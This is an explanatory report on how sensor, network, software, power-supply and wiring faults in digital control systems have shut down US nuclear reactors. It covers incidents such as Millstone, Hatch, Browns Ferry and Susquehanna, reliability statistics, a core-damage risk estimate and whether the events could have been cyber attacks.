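A sensor can stick at one value, drift away from the true one or stop sending a signal. The input card that receives its signal can fail in similar ways, or convert a correct signal into the wrong number. If the faulty reading goes to the control system, a controller will make an unneeded adjustment that disturbs the plant. If it goes to the protection system, it counts directly towards a scram.

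Electromagnetic interference from motors and radios can shut down a reactor even when nothing is broken, by adding a false signal to a wire or upsetting a microprocessor. In an earlier study that the NRC report summarises, interference caused most of the spurious trips and actuations, and human error also contributed significantly.

A sliver of metal on a circuit card triggered a false-signal trip at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut. Unit 3 is a pressurised-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water around the fuel liquid. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply of water, which boils to make steam for the turbine. If a steam pipe breaks, the steam pressure drops and the escaping steam cools the reactor too quickly. The protection system therefore responds to low steam pressure by scramming the reactor, closing valves in the steam pipes and pumping extra water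 into the reactor (safety injection).

A reactor at Millstone tripped from full power at 8:29 a.m. on 17 April 2005. Millstone's *Sequence of Events from Crew Debrief* (2005) lists an alarm for low steam-line pressure first. But the pressure had not fallen, and Millstone staff later wrote that plant conditions had not warranted a safety injection or a trip. The NRC attributes the signal to a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from a tin-coated surface. It had grown between two components on a logic card and caused a short circuit.

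Several channels normally have to agree before a reactor trips. This fault caused a trip on its own, probably because the card belonged to the logic that combines the channels' signals. A short circuit there could produce the same signal as agreement among the channels. The NRC also blames tin whiskers for the failure of an input relay at South Texas Unit 2 in 1999. The relay indicated a very low water level in a steam generator while the reactor was at full power. The plant replaced the relay.

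At Millstone, the false signal arose in only one of the protection system's two redundant halves, so only half of the injection and isolation equipment started. In a summary for the NRC, Millstone (2005) reported that operators started the rest by hand, presumably because they could not yet rule out a broken pipe. Dominion (2005), the plant's owner, said that closing the steam lines caused a safety valve to open, as designed, and that one valve closed slightly later than operators expected.

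Whether a digital fault caused this trip is debatable. A month later, the NRC (2005) blamed a circuit card in a "computerized reactor protection system", but the card used fixed logic circuits and ran no software. It was digital only in that it handled signals as either on or off.

### How a message can go wrong

A message on a plant network usually contains other data along with a reading, such as the addresses of the sender and recipient, the time, a sequence number and a checksum. The checksum is a number the sender calculates from the message's contents. The recipient repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

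*Digital Instrumentation & Controls Study with Operating Experience Data* (Ma and Liu, 2023) reproduces a list of communication failures from an international standard for industrial networks. The table below applies five of them to the imaginary reactor. Its water level is normally 90 centimetres, and the setpoint for a low-level scram is 30 centimetres. A transmitter sends the level to the feedwater controller ten times a second.

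| Fault | Example | Controller without checks | Controller with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Interference changes a reading of 90 to 26 | Adds water that the reactor doesn't need | Discards the message because the checksum is wrong |
| Delayed | A reading of 90 arrives 20 seconds late, when the level is 60 | Treats the old reading as current and adds no water | Discards the message because it is too old |
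| Inserted | A faulty device sends an extra reading of 26 between two genuine ones | Treats it as the latest level and adds water | Discards the message because its sequence number doesn't fit |
| Misaddressed | A reading of 40 from a condenser reaches the feedwater controller | Treats it as the reactor's water level and adds water | Discards the message because it comes from the wrong sender |
| Falsely accepted as genuine | A faulty device sends 26 with the expected address, sequence number and checksum | Adds water | Also adds water, because the message passes every check |

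Changing one binary digit can corrupt a reading. In binary, 90 is 01011010, or 64 + 16 + 8 + 2. If interference turns the first 1 into a 0, the reading drops by 64 to 26, which is below the scram setpoint.

Masquerade is the standard's term for a false message that looks genuine. An attacker can send such a message, but interference can also produce one. A controller can guard against some of these messages by testing whether the reading is plausible. A drop from 90 to 26 centimetres in a tenth of a second would mean the level was falling at 640 centimetres a second, so the controller could safely reject it. But a false reading that drifted slowly would pass, and a test that was too strict could reject a real, sudden change.

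Delayed messages seem to have contributed to the scram at Hatch Unit 1 on 23 April 2026, which followed the replacement of a network switch. Citing an NRC inspection report dated 16 July 2026, Weiss and Iadonisi wrote that the resulting network storm delayed data going to the turbine controller, and that the valves admitting steam to the turbine closed. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026) supports their account of what happened in the plant but lists the cause as unknown. It records that the valves closed slowly, over about a minute. Their closure raised the pressure in the reactor, which scrammed automatically.

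The slow closure suggests that the controller was still moving the valves, perhaps in response to outdated readings. A minute might have been long enough for operators to intervene, but their turbine displays had slowed or frozen. According to Weiss and Iadonisi, the operators didn't learn of the valve movement and rising pressure in time. The protection system still detected the high pressure and shut the reactor down.

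### When a level signal drops out

Most of the checks in the table discard the faulty message, so the controller gets no reading instead of a wrong one. A cut wire or a dead transmitter also leaves it without a reading. The controller's designers have to decide what it does when a reading is missing.

Suppose the level signal at the imaginary reactor drops out while the water is at 90 centimetres. The reactor also has a high-level setpoint at 140 centimetres, which trips the turbine because water carried with the steam could damage it. At high power, a turbine trip leads to a scram.

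A feedwater controller that reads a missing level signal as zero will respond as if the water were 90 centimetres too low and open the feedwater valves fully. If the level then rises from 90 centimetres at 2 centimetres a second, it reaches 140 centimetres after 25 seconds, the turbine trips and the reactor scrams. This shutdown is fault-induced because the water level really is high by then.

In the protection system, a zero reading would immediately cause a low-level channel to register a level below 30 centimetres. If enough of these channels read zero together, the reactor would trip on a false signal even though the water level was normal. A high-level channel that read zero would instead fail to register a real rise past 140 centimetres.

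A controller that holds the last value continues to read 90. If the plant is steady, nothing happens, and the signal may return before anyone notices. But suppose a feedwater pump weakens and the level starts to fall by half a centimetre a second. The controller doesn't respond, and the water falls the 60 centimetres to the scram setpoint in two minutes. With a working signal, the controller could have opened the valves further and perhaps avoided the shutdown.

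Holding the last value can also cause trouble even when no pump is weak. If the signal dropped out during a brief dip to 85 centimetres, the controller would keep trying to raise the level by 5 centimetres. Many controllers increase their correction for as long as an error lasts, and this error would never go away, so the water could eventually reach 140 centimetres and trip the turbine. Holding is more dangerous in the protection system, because channels stuck at 90 centimetres would not register a fall past 30, and the system could fail to trip the reactor.

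The third option is to mark the value as bad. Many instruments signal the bottom of their range with a current of 4 milliamperes and the top with 20, so a current of zero can't be a real reading. If the controller has two other transmitters, reading 89 and 91, it can use their average to keep the plant running and raise an alarm to alert the operators to the fault. If no good reading remains, the controller can leave the valves where they are and signal the operators to take over. They may still have to scram the reactor if they can't hold the level by hand.

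Designers must also decide how the protection system counts a bad channel. Suppose a scram requires low-level readings from two of three channels. If the bad channel counts as a vote to trip, one false reading from either of the others will shut the reactor down. If it counts as a vote against tripping, both of the others must work for the reactor to scram when the level really falls.

The system can also mark a reading's validity incorrectly, which the NRC report lists separately from an incorrect value. Marking a good reading as bad may take a working channel out of use unnecessarily, while marking a bad reading as good lets the controller use it in its calculations.

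A frozen reading can be especially hard to detect. The NRC report lists microprocessor failures, including one in which the microprocessor stops updating its output. The last number may look normal, and if another part of the system keeps sending it in new messages, their timestamps and checksums will be correct. One remedy is a counter that advances only when the sensor takes a new measurement. If the counter stops, the controller can mark the reading as bad.

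Digital faults can also mislead operators. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) warn in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* that deteriorating sensors can make it look as though something has disturbed the plant. An operator might then scram a healthy reactor, as apparently happened with the faulty condenser pressure switch.

### Network switches

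A failed network switch can stop every message that passes through it. Even if the sensors and controllers all work, the controllers receive no new readings and their commands don't arrive. Each controller then follows its own rule for missing data, so several pieces of equipment may change what they are doing at the same time.

Susquehanna Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania, upgraded to a digital feedwater and level control system with two network switches in 2011. On 9 November 2012, a data storm locked up one of the switches and the plant lost control of the water level, so operators scrammed the reactor by hand. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, describes the event but doesn't explain why the second switch failed to keep the system working.

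The plant had plenty of warning before the scram. According to the NRC guide, operating experience reports described this problem between April 2007, when the agency issued its notice on Browns Ferry, and September 2012. After the scram, the NRC documented that Susquehanna had failed to evaluate this experience for its new control system.

### Controller software

Software doesn't wear out, so its faults have usually been there since it was written. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006) describes such a fault as dormant until particular conditions trigger it. For example, a feedwater controller that divides by the difference between two flow readings might work for years, then crash when the readings are equal and it tries to divide by zero.

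Testing may not reveal the fault, because engineers can rarely try every path through a large program. Tests also compare the software with its written requirements, so they may miss a mistake in those requirements.

Once triggered, a software failure can spread to the valves the software controls, then to the feedwater system and finally to the whole plant. In the model Chu and colleagues propose, how far it spreads depends on the state of the plant at the time. A backup pump might make up for a valve that closes by mistake, but not if the pump is out for maintenance.

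Programs can fail without crashing. The NRC report also lists tasks that hang in an endless loop, respond too late or too early, or respond on time with the wrong answer. Many controllers use a watchdog timer to catch hangs. The software has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it stops, the timer runs out and restarts the controller or switches to a backup. A watchdog can miss a wrong answer because the program may still be resetting the timer on schedule. It can also act when the computer hasn't failed, interrupting control unnecessarily.

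The consequences of a controller fault depend partly on how much equipment the controller runs. Ma and Liu repeat an example from the Electric Power Research Institute, which works with electricity companies, in which a single controller runs both feedwater valves and both feedwater pumps at a pressurised-water reactor. If the controller malfunctions, it can send too much water to both steam generators at once and trip the reactor. With separate controllers, the same fault might have affected only one valve or pump.

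Documented shutdowns caused by a specific flaw in the code are hard to find. When Chu and colleagues reviewed software failures, the descriptions often had too little detail to establish how the software had failed. The 2006 Browns Ferry shutdown began when controllers locked up, but the NRC notice doesn't identify a particular programming error.

Other records leave open whether software was involved. On 30 August 2008, the turbine control system at Brunswick Unit 2 in North Carolina malfunctioned. One of the valves that let steam bypass the turbine opened partway and closed, and then four opened fully. The supervisor ordered a manual scram, but an automatic scram signal came just as the operator began to carry out the order. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2008* (2008) attributes the automatic signal to low pressure in a hydraulic supply to other turbine valves. It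 traces the low pressure to the control system, which combined electronics with hydraulics, but doesn't record which part had failed, so Brunswick can't count as a confirmed digital case.

### Power supplies

A controller with sound hardware and software still stops if it loses power. On 16 February 2005, redundant power supplies failed in the digital feedwater control system at Ginna, a pressurised-water reactor in New York State. These supplies fed the input and output equipment, which reads the sensors and sends commands to the valves. The main feedwater valves closed, the steam generators lost their normal source of water and the reactor tripped automatically. The industry report passage that Ma and Liu quote doesn't explain why the power supplies failed.

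The valves may have closed by design, since engineers generally choose the position a valve takes when it loses its command signal. A closed feedwater valve can't overfill a steam generator, but at full power the water already there soon boils away. An open valve keeps supplying water but can overfill the steam generator. Leaving the valve where it is gives operators some time, but the flow no longer adjusts when the reactor's power changes. In all three cases, the plant couldn't run at full power for long unless someone took control of the feedwater.

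Partial failures can be harder to diagnose. The NRC report lists damaged capacitors and erratic output among power supply faults. If the voltage dips briefly, a processor may restart and appear to be working normally by the time a technician checks it. One card may also produce wrong readings while others on the same supply keep working.

### Wiring, settings and replacement parts

Equipment can also cause a shutdown by working exactly as wired or configured when the wiring or settings are wrong. This happened at Susquehanna Unit 2 in August 2011, about 15 months before its network switch locked up. Staff were running the quarterly test of the high-level turbine trip for the first time since installing the digital feedwater system. The turbine was supposed to trip only if two of the three water-level channels registered a high level, but it tripped when staff tested the first channel, and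 the reactor scrammed from full power.

According to the NRC guide, the cause was an incorrectly connected jumper, a short wire that joins two points in a circuit. Requiring two channels to agree is like wiring two switches in series, so that current flows only when both are closed. The jumper bypassed one switch, so the other could trip the turbine alone.

The error would not have shown during normal operation, when no channel registered a high level. If the test had not exposed it, one faulty transmitter might have done so later. The test created a false high level in one channel, but the turbine did trip, so the scram was a correct response and the shutdown was fault-induced. It was one of the "numerous reactor trips and downpowers" that the NRC guide records while the plant was introducing the system.

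Work on digital equipment also preceded two shutdowns at Hatch. The 2008 shutdown followed a software update. If Weiss and Iadonisi are right, the 2026 shutdown happened because staff had replaced a failed network switch with one that had the wrong setting.

A replacement part can introduce a type of fault that the old part could not have had. In 2012, the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina replaced circuit boards in its solid-state protection system, the type of system that had tripped Millstone Unit 3. The new boards used programmable logic, which engineers develop with software. The NRC found that the plant had not adequately evaluated the possibility of a common-cause failure, in which one software fault disables several boards that should fail independently. The guide doesn't connect the new boards with any shutdown.

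## How often do digital faults shut reactors down?

Digital faults shut down American reactors two or three times a year between 2016 and 2023. In its 2026 study for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory attributed 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in those eight years (5.6 per cent) to digital equipment. The yearly share varied between 2 and 11 per cent. With roughly 95 reactors in service, 19 trips in eight years is one for every 40 years that a reactor operates.

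The rate is uncertain because it is based on only 19 trips. If the trips were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would run from one trip in 66 years to one in 26. They may not have been independent, since seven of the study's 43 digital events happened at one plant, River Bend in Louisiana. The total also depends on which events the researchers found and classified as digital.

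### What the event reports contain

The laboratory searched the Licensee Event Reports for words such as "digital", "software", "microprocessor" and "PLC" and found 206 candidates. After reading them, the researchers kept 43, out of 1,580 reports filed in the period. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) acknowledge in a conference paper on the same work, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, that borderline cases came down to judgement. They don't report how often two reviewers would have agreed. The search could also have missed relevant events, such as a failed network switch, because the published keywords don't include "network" or "controller".

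Turbine controls accounted for nine of the events and feedwater controls for eight. Only three involved the protection system. (These numbers come from percentages in the NRC report, which imply a total of 42 events rather than 43.) About 93 per cent of the events occurred while the reactor was producing power, but reactors produce power about 90 per cent of the time anyway.

The researchers classed 23 events as hardware-related and 20 as software-related. Design, manufacturing and installation faults caused eight of the hardware events, human error caused seven, and ageing and other internal component failures caused only five. Of the software events, nine came from design or modelling errors, five from incorrect logic and five from wrong configurations or setpoints.

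The chance that a digital fault will shut down a reactor is almost certainly much lower than 44 per cent, even though 19 of the 43 reports involve trips. A plant has to report nearly every trip, but it usually does not have to report a controller that fails and hands over to its backup. Suppose that 1,000 digital faults occur, 20 of them trip a reactor, and another 20 meet some other condition for reporting. The database would then hold 40 reports, half of them about trips, although only 2 per cent of the faults had caused one.

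Digital events rose from 1.4 per cent of all event reports in 2016 to 5.6 per cent in 2023, mostly because the total fell from 364 reports to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight, and three of the eight took place at Vogtle Unit 3, a new reactor in Georgia that had not yet entered commercial operation. The laboratory did not test the trend statistically, and the numbers may be too small to show a real one.

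### Faults that never reached the regulator

Plants also report equipment problems to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body whose database includes many faults too minor for an event report. Of the 2,104 entries from 1997 to 2023 that plants had filed under digital, cyber or instrumentation conditions, the laboratory identified 636 as potentially digital. The types of failure recorded in the two databases are quite different.

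| | Event reports, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital events | 43 | 636 |
| Hardware-related | 53% | 77% |
| Software-related | 47% | 28% |
| Turbine controls | 21% | 1% |
| Core monitoring | 10% | 5% |
| Radiation monitoring | 7% | 27% |
| Plant process computer | Not listed separately | 26% |

The industry percentages for hardware and software add up to more than 100 because 31 events involved both. Radiation monitors and the process computer, which collects and displays plant data, dominate the industry database but seldom trip a reactor. A turbine controller can trip a reactor within seconds, so its failures are much more likely to appear in an event report.

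Processors were the most commonly identified component in the industry database, with 127 events, followed by general-purpose computers with 69 and software with 54. PLCs accounted for 22. Often the device had stopped working, though some locked up, lost communication or produced wrong output. The cause was unknown in 433 of the 489 hardware events and 109 of the 178 software events. Ageing accounts for 33 of the 56 hardware events with a known cause, but ageing may be easier to recognise than a design flaw.

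The industry database also seems to have gaps. Its yearly count peaked at 57 in 2001, mostly stayed between 19 and 37 from 2004 to 2018, and fell to two in 2023. The NRC report suggests that better design and maintenance may have contributed to the decline. Yet the laboratory found eight digital events for 2023 in the event reports, which should be the smaller collection. The event reports also include nine turbine control events in eight years, while the industry database has only seven in 27 years. Some of the missing events may be in the industry database under other labels. Either way, the drop more likely reflects a change in how plants record faults than a sudden improvement in the equipment.

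### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, researchers divide the number of failures by the total time the devices were in service. If US plants had 500 PLCs throughout the 27 years, the devices accumulated 13,500 years of service, and the 22 PLC events amount to about one failure every 614 years of service. If there were 5,000 PLCs, the rate was about one failure every 6,140 years. Both PLC totals are hypothetical, and the data don't show which is closer to the actual number.

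For this reason, the laboratory calculated no failure rates of its own. The industry database records operating hours for pumps, valves and generators, but not for software. Liu and colleagues conclude that plants must record which digital components they have, how long these run or how often they have to act, and why they fail before routine estimates are possible. Researchers could use the operating hours of the pump or valve that a failed controller operated, but this would leave out every controller that had never failed and make the rate too high.

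The NRC report collects several failure rates from other industries, and they vary widely. One database that combines more than 50 published sources gives a typical rate of 1.5 failures per million hours for a PLC's processor, or one in 76 years. A Norwegian handbook for the offshore oil and gas industry gives 17.6, or one in six and a half years. The two sources may define failure differently, and neither figure is for PLCs in nuclear plants.

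Aviation has better records of service hours. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of service between 1980 and 2004, or about one per five million hours. Because reporting was voluntary, they treated this rate as a lower bound.

### Earlier searches of the event reports

Researchers have searched the NRC's event reports for digital faults several times since the 1990s. The 2026 report summarises an NRC review of the years 1990 to 1993 and a later one by Brookhaven National Laboratory. *A Study of Nuclear Power Plant Events That Involve Instrumentation and Control* (Jackson and Brill, 2000) covered the five years starting in 1994.

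| Years | Researchers | Digital event reports | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | NRC | 79 | 20 |
| 1994–1998 | Jackson and Brill | 446 | 89 |
| 2005–May 2016 | Brookhaven | 97 | 9 |
| 2016–2023 | Idaho | 43 | 5 |

The fourfold jump and the 90 per cent fall that followed probably reflect differences in how the researchers searched and what they counted as a digital event, since changes in reliability can't plausibly explain swings that large. Jackson and Brill counted an especially wide range of events, including failures of scheduling programs to warn staff when tests were due, and an electrical fault in a freight lift that disrupted a microprocessor in a circuit breaker and tripped the reactor.

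Jackson and Brill found that digital faults contributed to 60 of 484 reactor trips, or 12 a year. That is 12 per cent of the trips, though their abstract gives the figure as about 9 per cent. For 2016 to 2023, the Idaho researchers counted an average of 2.4 a year, 80 per cent fewer. Other trips fell by only about half, from 85 a year to 40. Some of the difference must come from the Idaho researchers' stricter test, because they counted only trips that digital failures had caused. But digital equipment also became more common between the two periods, so its reliability may have improved a great deal.

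An analysis of digital failures from 1990 to 1993 classed 24 of 62 events as spurious trips or system actuations. Human error caused eight of them, software seven, hardware five and electromagnetic interference four. The text of the NRC report names interference as the predominant cause, but its table contradicts this.

Timing can distort these counts too. Jackson and Brill found 133 digital events in 1994 and an average of 78 a year over the next four years. They suggested, without counting the upgrades, that plants may have carried out many digital upgrades in 1994 and run into start-up and learning problems. This is plausible because installation errors and defective parts tend to show up in the first months of use, when staff are also least familiar with the equipment. Hardware faults made up most of the excess in 1994, and the 2023 events at Vogtle also came early in the reactor's life.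 A survey taken just after a wave of upgrades is therefore likely to overstate the equipment's long-run failure rate.

### Two studies of protection systems

Protection systems are easier to study because there are fewer of them and researchers know which plants have which type. *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience* (Bickel, 2008) examined the first generation of digital protection systems at seven US reactors. From 1984 to 2006, these systems ran for a total of 1.27 million hours, or about 145 years, and had 141 recorded events. That is roughly one event per reactor-year, but most were not shutdowns. They included sensors drifting out of calibration and staff loading the wrong constants into every channel.

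In a later article for Nuclear Engineering International, Bickel extended the data to cover 1979 to 2008. The larger set contains 208 event reports and 76 automatic trips, but the article doesn't separate the spurious trips from the necessary ones. Bickel wrote it to answer the common objection that there was too little experience with digital protection systems to show that they were reliable. He argued that the record was already good enough to set a realistic target for how often a system may fail when needed. Calibration, hardware and data handling caused more than 30 times as many common-cause failures as software did, so Bickel thought it reasonable to base estimates mainly on hardware and human error.

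The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had objected to applying such methods to software. The usual calculation assumes that a component fails at some moment, stays failed until the next test and then gets repaired. This assumption doesn't suit a dormant software error, which a routine test may never trigger.

Bickel accepted the distinction and estimated a separate rate for software, but based it on only one software error. One error in 1.27 million hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 230,000 hours to one in 50 million hours. The data therefore support Bickel's case fairly well for calibration and hardware faults, which have recurred for decades, but poorly for software.

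Eide (2016), in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, produced actual failure rates for two Westinghouse protection systems, using US records from 1998 to 2015. The solid-state protection system, the type that tripped Millstone Unit 3 in 2005, was in use at about 45 plants. Eide estimated that each had 32 of its main logic cards, which adds up to about 227 million hours of service. Plants noticed two relevant failures as they happened. Eide added half a failure, a standard correction that keeps a count of zero from implying a rate of zero:

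2.5 ÷ 227,000,000 ≈ 1.1 failures per 100 million hours

Staff found other failures only by testing the cards, and Eide estimated these separately at about one in every 21,000 tests. Some reports were too vague to show whether an event qualified, so such events counted as a half or a quarter. Eide recommended a very broad probability distribution for the resulting rates, with a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between about a ten-thousandth of the estimate and four and a half times it.

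These rates cover only failures that could lead to a missed trip. Eide excluded cases in which a card sent a spurious trip signal, noting that they affect plant operation and could be analysed separately. The study with the most careful denominator therefore contains no rate for spurious trips. Its logic cards also run no software, so the Idaho researchers, who adopted a definition of digital equipment based on programmable devices, might not have counted them.

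### Does digital equipment cause more shutdowns than analogue?

The best-documented case for digital equipment is Oconee, a plant in South Carolina with three reactors. According to Power Magazine's *Top Plants*, component failures in its old analogue control system commonly caused two reactor trips a year. The plant finished installing a digital replacement in late 1998, and by about 2009 no equipment failure in the new system had tripped a reactor. This is unlikely to be luck, because even if the old system had caused only one trip every two years, about five more would have been expected by then.

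The magazine also describes faults that did not trip the reactor. The reactor kept running when a fuse disconnect failed in the power supply of the new control rod drives. Individual rod power supplies failed as well, but backups kept the rods from dropping into the core. The turbine controls' ability to tolerate a faulty valve position reading had prevented several trips. Successes like these rarely appear in event databases. In its review of digital failures, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) warned that its data included several failures of digital feedwater controls but almost nothing about the improvements plants had seen after installing them.

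However, Oconee's digital controls added redundancy that the original controls lacked, so an analogue system with backups might have prevented many of the same trips. The magazine's claim also covers only equipment failures, so it doesn't rule out trips caused by software errors or wrong settings.

Feedwater control was the area where digital equipment could help most. Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012) report in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* that nearly 40 per cent of trips at Westinghouse-designed plants from 1979 to 1985 had some connection with feedwater control. Many happened while operators were adjusting the flow by hand. This is difficult because adding cold feedwater to a steam generator makes its contents shrink, so the water level drops before it rises. An operator who reacts to the drop by adding more water can end up with far too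 much. The effect is strongest at low power, when the feedwater is coldest.

A digital controller can allow for this delay and do a job that analogue controls often did badly. Upgrades that began in 2006 gave the McGuire and Catawba plants in North and South Carolina automatic level control at low power, where manual control had sometimes caused trips, according to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, an article from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. EPRI's *Improving Reliability Through Digital Feedwater Level Control* lists fewer potential trips among the expected benefits of such an upgrade. Neither source gives trip counts from before and after. Westinghouse, which employed Thomas and colleagues, also supplies control systems, and all three organisations had reasons to favour modernisation.

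The strongest numbers on spurious trips come from the offshore industry. The Norwegian handbook in the NRC report gives separate rates for them, in failures per million hours.

| Component | Hardwired safety system | Programmable safety system | Standard PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Logic or processor | 0.3 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Output | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

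On these figures, a single hardwired chain would cause a spurious trip about once every 114 years, a programmable safety system once every 14 years and a standard PLC once every nine. The handbook relied heavily on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgement for these components, so the eightfold gap between the two safety systems is largely an estimate. The totals also don't reflect that one processor can do the work of many hardwired circuits. Still, it makes sense that a few fixed circuits would send fewer false signals than a computer doing the same simple job.

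Hardwired systems can also hide design errors equivalent to software bugs. Bickel describes two at Millstone Unit 1, one in a relay circuit and one in cross-wired logic, that went unnoticed for about ten years. Both could have disabled emergency equipment when it was needed, but they provide little evidence about spurious shutdowns.

None of these studies compares digital and analogue equipment like for like. Such a comparison would need two groups of reactors whose controls do the same job and have the same redundancy and similar age, with a record of every spurious trip and every hour in service. An NRC-sponsored study in 1998 came closest in design, comparing a digital safety system with the analogue one it might replace. But it estimated how often the hardware would be unavailable when needed, not how often it would cause spurious trips, and it relied on failure data from other industries.

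The evidence suggests that well-tested digital controls with backups cause fewer shutdowns than the single-channel analogue controls they replaced. For simple protection logic, digital systems may well cause more shutdowns than analogue ones. Digital faults are a minor cause of shutdowns across the US fleet. They caused 19 trips between 2016 and 2023, compared with about 320 from other causes.

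## Did these shutdowns endanger the plants, and were they cyber incidents?

Neither shutdown came close to damaging fuel, but each added a small risk because it made the reactor depend on equipment that could have failed. There is no evidence that anyone attacked either plant, so whether the shutdowns were "cyber incidents" depends mostly on whether that term covers accidents.

### Safe, but an unnecessary challenge

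In its July 2007 reply to Congress, the NRC wrote that every safety system at Browns Ferry had performed as designed and that the operator had followed procedure. The failed pumps were not safety equipment, and designers expect non-safety equipment to fail sometimes. NRC rules therefore require safety systems to keep working despite any credible failure elsewhere in the plant. On this view, the shutdown was evidence that the design worked. Southern Company's spokeswoman likewise told Krebs that the malfunction at Hatch had never endangered the plant.

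Three months before that reply, the NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) had been less reassuring, stating that the event "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems" and put the reactor in a potentially unstable condition. It said the danger from a similar event would depend on which devices were on the network. If the data storm at Browns Ferry had also locked up the feedwater controllers, the reactor would have lost its normal water supply along with its recirculation pumps.

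According to Electricity Forum, Representatives Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, who chaired the House homeland security committee and its cyber-security subcommittee, argued that Browns Ferry showed a "non-safety" system could still affect the plant's safety. They were right, because a failure in such a system can cause the initial problem.

Jackson and Brill found the same pattern in a second part of their study, which covered 217 of the more serious events at US reactors between 1984 and 1997. Instrumentation or control failures started 65 of them and contributed to 21 more. Those 86 events involved 109 failures, of which 46 were in safety equipment and 60 in control systems or supporting equipment such as power supplies. Feedwater control accounted for 12. The study didn't separate digital equipment from analogue.

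The NRC's two statements about Browns Ferry are compatible, because the reply to Congress describes the event's outcome and the notice describes the risk it posed to the plant. The remaining question is how large that risk was.

### How much risk a shutdown adds

Every shutdown is a demand on the equipment that removes decay heat. Weiss made this point about Hatch, telling the Washington Post that there was always a chance of something going wrong. Several layers of equipment would normally have to fail before the fuel overheated. The yearly risk from unneeded shutdowns is therefore

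added risk = extra shutdowns per year × chance of core damage per shutdown

Digital faults caused about one trip for every 40 years of reactor operation between 2016 and 2023. For the chance of core damage, 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable starting figure. Jackson and Brill used it as the cut-off for their serious events, and most trips must have fallen below it. They counted about 16 such events a year, not all of them trips, while US reactors tripped about 97 times a year in the mid-1990s. The result is

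1/40 × 1/100,000 = 1/4,000,000

or one chance in four million per reactor per year. The NRC's usual benchmark for a reactor's total risk of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year, and estimates for individual US reactors are often a few in 100,000. If a plant's total were 3 in 100,000, shutdowns from digital faults would make up slightly less than 1 per cent of it.

That may be too low, because a few very serious events can dominate an average. Jackson and Brill sorted their events by the chance that each would lead to core damage, given the equipment that had failed.

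| Chance of core damage | All events | Events involving instrumentation or control failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 34 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 116 | 48 |

A more pessimistic estimate gives each event a value near the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.032 for the top one. The chances then add up to

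(1 × 0.032) + (7 × 0.0032) + (93 × 0.00032) + (116 × 0.000032) ≈ 0.088

and the single worst event supplies more than a third of the total. Suppose that all 217 events were trips, and that reactors tripped 97 times a year throughout the 14 years, or about 1,360 times. The average chance of core damage per trip would be about 6.5 in 100,000. At one digital trip every 40 years, the added risk would be about one in 600,000 per year, or roughly 5 per cent of a total of 3 in 100,000. This is probably an overestimate, since some of the events involved no trip and reactors tripped far more often in the 1980s.

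Both results are averages, and the risk of a particular shutdown depends on what else is broken at the time. If a reactor has two backup water systems, either of which is enough, and each fails independently once in 25 demands, both fail together once in 625. If one is already out for repair, the reactor is left without backup water once in 25 demands, 25 times as often. Hatch's larger injection system had failed a routine test two months before the 2008 scram, so the same software update would have been more dangerous in early January.

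The Hatch shutdown was probably the riskier of the two, even with that system working, because the reactor lost its normal feedwater and needed the backups. Browns Ferry kept its feedwater, and its main additional hazard was possible power swings before the operators scrammed the reactor.

### Could the NRC rule out an attack?

Thompson and Langevin wrote to the NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, in mid-May 2007. iTnews' *Congressmen want explanation on nuclear power plant incident* reports that they compared the event to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with traffic until it stops working. They argued that until someone explained the traffic, neither TVA nor the NRC could rule out such an attack. According to Robert Lemos's *"Data storm" blamed for nuclear-plant shutdown* (2007), on the security site SecurityFocus, they also wrote that statements by NRC representatives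 to committee staff suggested an outside origin was possible.

The committee asked for an answer by 14 June. Klein replied on 20 July and conceded that the NRC had not conclusively found the source. But the agency was confident that no cyber attack had taken place, because the control network was physically and electrically independent of any network that reached outside the plant. Nobody could operate the pump drives' controllers remotely, and a review of plant data had found no sign of outside influence. Klein also cited the way the components had failed, but did not explain why this was evidence against an attack.

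This reasoning is sound if the network had no route in from outside, because investigators could then exclude an outside source without finding the real one. OODA Loop, a security news site, described the two representatives as "alarmed and likely confused" by the NRC notice. That seems unfair, because the argument depends entirely on the network's isolation, and Klein's letter states that the network was isolated but doesn't describe how anyone had checked.

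Other plants had reason to be less confident in their networks. In 2003, the Slammer worm disrupted systems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was offline at the time. Eight months after Klein's letter, the Hatch shutdown showed that an engineer could work on a business computer without knowing it could reset a control system. In May 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found links between TVA's internet-connected corporate network and systems that controlled power production. Krebs's summary of that audit doesn't connect the finding to the pump drives at Browns Ferry.

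Even on an isolated network, a worker could have caused the storm deliberately or plugged in an infected laptop. Nothing in the public record suggests that either happened, and an accidental fault is much more likely, because such faults had already caused similar failures in other industries.

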